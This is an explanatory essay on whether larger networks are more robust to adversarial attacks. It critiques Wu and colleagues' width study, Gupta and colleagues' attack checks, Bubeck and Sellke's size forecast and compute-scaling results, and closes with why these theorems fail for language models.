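Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training works better in larger networks, and wide networks became the standard choice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, examined that gain more closely. They write the training loss on one example as

$$\mathrm{loss}(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\big[\mathrm{loss}(x',y)-\mathrm{loss}(x,y)\big].$$

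The first term rewards correct answers, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises answers that an attack can change. At λ = 1 this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the experiments used TRADES, a related method whose second term compares the network's predictions at x and x′. Its inventors recommended λ = 6.

An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and gives the same answer throughout the allowed region. Wu and colleagues use "perturbation stability" for the share of images on which the answer stays the same throughout that region, whether it is right or wrong. They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at three widths and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. A network ten times as wide has about a hundred times as many parameters. The table gives percentages of test images, and its fifth column is the difference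 between the third and the fourth.

| Relative width | Correct, λ = 6 | Stable, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Stable but wrong, λ = 6 | Robust at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 | 21.5 | 48.0 (λ = 9) |
| 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 13.8 | 55.6 (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 13.1 | 56.4 (λ = 18) |

Wider networks were more accurate but less stable, so the paper concludes that they are more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The fifth column suggests a milder conclusion. From the narrowest network to the widest, stability fell by 2 percentage points, but the share of stable wrong answers fell by more than 8 points and the share of stable correct answers rose by more than 6. The narrowest network was more stable because it gave more wrong answers that the attack did not change. Among correctly classified images, the attack failed on 63 per cent for the narrowest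 network and 64 per cent for the widest.

With the original form of adversarial training, greater width has a clearer drawback. At λ = 1, the attack failed on 62 per cent of the narrowest network's correct answers but 59 per cent of the widest network's. Robust accuracy still rose overall with width, from 48.0 to 50.1 per cent, because the widest network had so many more correct answers before the attack.

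The evidence that too much width lowers robust accuracy at a fixed λ comes from comparing networks of relative widths 5 and 10. With TRADES, accuracy under the PGD attack falls by 0.3 points between the two, less than the variation between repeated runs of the wider network. Wu and colleagues also tested the same networks with three other attacks, and the wider network was slightly more robust under each. Under the most damaging of the four attacks, its accuracy was 52.7 per cent, against 52.1 for the narrower one. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. With the original form of adversarial training, the drop under PGD was larger, about one point for most values of λ.

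The paper explains the loss of stability with a bound from the lazy regime, where the weights stay near their random start. For a network of width m with H layers in this regime, the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH) near a given input. The paper attributes the greater fragility of wider networks to this bound. But an upper bound that rises with width does not show that the slope rises. By the theorems on random networks, the slope at the random start is of order √d at any width when the scores are of order 1, so the bound is far too high when m is much larger than d. The kernel measurements also show that networks like these leave the lazy regime early in training.

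The direct measurement is better evidence. The steepest slope encountered during the attack in training was larger in wider networks. But this is the slope of the loss, and by the margin-over-Lipschitz rule, a steeper function can be just as robust if its scores are also larger.

The practical advice is better supported than the explanation. A larger λ helped the wide network most, and tripling the recommended value raised its robust accuracy by 2.25 points. Because finding the best λ for a wide network takes many training runs, Wu and colleagues propose tuning it on a very narrow one and recording the ratio between the two terms of the loss when training ends. As the wide network trains, their algorithm raises λ when the penalty term is too large relative to that ratio and lowers it when the term is too small. For the widest network, the algorithm settled at λ = 16.4 and reached 56.5 per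 cent robust accuracy, matching a manual search over six values in about a quarter of the computing time.

### When the attack is too weak

Measured robust accuracy is too high when an attack misses some adversarial perturbations, and this distorts a comparison of network sizes if the attack misses more of them in one network than in another. Suppose a narrow and a wide network both have a true robust accuracy of 30 per cent. If the attack succeeds on 95 per cent of the vulnerable images in the narrow network and 80 per cent in the wide one, the measured figures are 33.5 and 44 per cent. The wide network then appears 10.5 percentage points more robust, although the two are equally robust.

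Such a difference can easily arise because PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat when the network is very confident, and a larger network that fits its data better is often more confident. The step size also matters. Wu and colleagues found that the step of 0.003 used in earlier papers was less effective than their own step of 0.007.

Gupta and colleagues designed their experiments around this problem. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10, all without adversarial examples. They trained each at ten widths, from too small to fit the data to heavily over-parameterised. They then attacked 1,000 test images at a range of radii, first with PGD and then with AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four attacks. Two of the four adjust their own step size and follow the gradients of differences between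 scores, which do not flatten as cross-entropy does. The third looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients.

They also ran a program that checks PGD for six known kinds of failure, and it reported none. Under both PGD and AutoAttack, larger networks made fewer errors in all three families, and robustness kept improving with size after accuracy on unaltered images had stopped improving.

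This makes it unlikely that the gain is an artefact of a known kind of attack failure. The gain does not make the large networks robust in absolute terms. Feng and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept less than 5 per cent accuracy under a working attack, and the new result shows only that an attacker needs a somewhat larger perturbation when the network is wider. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 50 per cent is about 3 points either way, so the overall trend is reliable but the ranking of neighbouring widths is not.

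The study's design also leaves the cause uncertain. For each network, Gupta and colleagues kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out images, which is a form of early stopping. The networks may not have fitted any label noise, so the law of robustness, which covers only networks that do, may not apply to them.

The two studies are compatible on the main point, because robust accuracy also rose in the adversarially trained networks when their width went from 1 to 5. The supposed harm from width concerns stability, which also counts wrong answers, and one further doubling of width at a fixed λ. Gupta and colleagues used ordinary training, which has no λ, so their experiments cannot show whether a fixed penalty limits wide networks. Von Berg and colleagues found that stability under ordinary training rose with width before levelling off. The fall in stability therefore seems to come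 from adversarial training with a fixed λ, or from the architectures in those experiments, rather than from width itself.

### The size forecast

Bubeck and Sellke forecast 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. Both forecasts come from the product nd, the parameter count at which the law permits a Lipschitz constant of about 1 for inputs of length 1.

That is a far stronger demand than the usual tests make. A score of ±1 with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is safe within a radius equal to the length of the whole image. The usual Euclidean test radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and for an image of length 27.7 this is only 1/55 of its length. A Lipschitz constant of 55 is enough to guarantee it. If we ignore constants, the law then requires

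$$p\ \ge\ \frac{nd}{55^2}=\frac{50{,}000\cdot3{,}072}{3{,}025}\approx 51{,}000$$

parameters, which is about one per training image. At this radius the factor d has disappeared, and the law adds nothing to the old rule that fitting n examples takes about n parameters.

The mismatch in norm weakens the comparison with MNIST in the same way. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 0.3 · 28 = 8.4, while a typical digit has a length of about 9.4. A Euclidean Lipschitz constant cannot guarantee safety at that distance, because two images of length 9.4 with no negative pixels are at most 13.3 apart, so balls of radius 8.4 around two differently labelled digits would overlap.

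A Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm could provide the guarantee, but it would have to be at most 9.4/0.3, or about 31, after inputs are rescaled to length 1. A function's Euclidean constant is never larger than its maximum-norm constant, so the law applies and requires 60,000 · 784/31², or about 49,000 parameters. With the effective dimension of 15 to 150 that Bubeck and Sellke assume, the requirement falls below 10,000. They believe that a version of their law holds for the maximum norm, but it would have to be much stronger than this direct translation to support the MNIST forecast.

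The jump in robust accuracy at about 200,000 parameters also concerns new images, which the law does not cover, so it does not confirm that nd is the relevant size. An equally plausible explanation is that smaller networks could not fit the altered training images with the algorithm Mądry and colleagues used.

If the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 are divided by the same factors as for MNIST, between 5 and 52, the forecast is 3 to 30 million parameters. The widest network of Wu and colleagues has about 46 million. Trained on the 50,000 original images with the adjusted λ, it reached 54.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. So if the forecast has the right threshold for CIFAR-10, a network can pass it and still be vulnerable on nearly half of the images. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a necessary size, but it is a reason to doubt that robust ImageNet classifiers are missing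 only because networks are too small.

### Size, data and compute

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since the first adversarially trained networks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, went from 44 to 71 per cent in six years for attacks in the maximum norm. It also notes that the leading models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. Model size, data and computing time all grew over that period, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone which of them mattered.

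The results of Wu and colleagues roughly separate the effect of extra data from that of extra width. Their best network without additional data reached 54.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. A somewhat shallower network of the same relative width, trained with extra unlabelled images, reached 60.0 per cent, more than 5 points higher. Doubling that network's width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, added less than 2 points, bringing it to 61.8 per cent.

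*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) separates the factors more systematically. It fits curves that predict robust accuracy from model size and the amount of training data, and uses them to choose the best combination for a given computing budget. According to every version of the fitted curves, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6 per cent robust accuracy, about one point higher.

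The reason is a trade-off between network size and the number of training images. If the computation per training step is proportional to the number of parameters, a network 3.4 times smaller can process 3.4 times as many images within the same budget. At this budget, the additional images helped more than additional parameters would have. With a larger budget, both should grow. The best network in the paper was larger than the old record holder, was trained on 500 million samples, and reached 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack and 93.7 per cent on unaltered images. This was a record when the paper appeared in April 2024.

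Most of that data must be synthetic, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. One network trained on synthetic images alone still reached 71.7 per cent. Enough synthetic images can thus replace the originals almost completely, at least if the model that generates them was trained on real data.

These numbers fit badly with the idea that over-parameterisation makes networks robust. The 267-million-parameter network has 70 layers. The 2024 record holder has 94 at the same relative width, so it probably has about 360 million parameters. If most of the 500 million samples it was trained on were different images, it had fewer parameters than training examples and was not over-parameterised by the definition used for the theorems.

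With this many examples, the product nd is about 1.5 trillion, or 20 billion with an effective dimension of 40, so the network is at least 50 times too small for a smooth fit. It was nevertheless more robust than networks trained on less data, for which nd is much smaller. This does not contradict the law, which covers only networks that fit the noise in their labels, and a network with fewer parameters than examples probably can't. More data makes it harder to fit noisy labels smoothly, but also makes the network less likely to fit them at all. The theorems on early stopping describe this situation better, because they show that the error under attack falls as the number of examples grows, provided that training does not fit the noise.

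Extra computation alone will not close the remaining gap quickly. The scaling curves of Debenedetti and colleagues show that more computation improves adversarially trained networks less than ordinary ones. The records are broadly consistent with this, since about one image in four was still vulnerable in 2024, at a radius that hardly changes what a person sees. The curves can only be extrapolated beyond the budgets in these papers, and a better training method could shift them, as a better choice of model size already has.

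### Why text is different

Most of the premises of these theorems fail for language models, which are much larger than any of these image classifiers. The first to fail is the idea of a small perturbation. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first layer turns each token into a vector. One can define a Lipschitz constant with respect to these vectors, but an attacker who types text can only replace, add or delete whole tokens. If any two token vectors are at least 1 apart, a certificate of radius 0.4 around an embedded sentence covers no other sentence of the same length, because changing even one token moves the input by at least 1.

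The attacker also does not have to stay close to an original. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can add any text that works, and 20 additional tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ combinations. An altered photograph still shows the same object, so the right answer is clear, but a longer or reworded request may call for a different answer. The definition of robust accuracy then needs a separate rule for which answer is correct.

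Isoperimetry has a counterpart for tokens, but natural text violates it. If the 1,000 tokens of a document were independent, any quantity that changes by at most 1/1,000 when one token changes would have a chance below 10⁻⁵³ of being 0.25 or more from its mean. The share of English tokens is such a quantity, but if half of the documents are in English and half in French, it is always about 0.5 from its mean. The size law covers a mixture of two components, but the number of training examples it requires grows with the number of components, and text varies by language, subject, author and format all at once.

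The noise premise holds better for text than for photographs, because the next word is often uncertain, but the assumption that the model fits the noise fails. A model that sees most passages only once or a few times learns the probabilities of the possible next words and does not memorise which one followed, except in passages that recur often. Applying the law anyway, with 10 trillion training tokens and an effective dimension of only 100, would give nd = 10¹⁵, a thousand times the parameter count of a trillion-parameter model. This would not be evidence that the model is too small to be robust, for the same reason as with the CIFAR-10 record.
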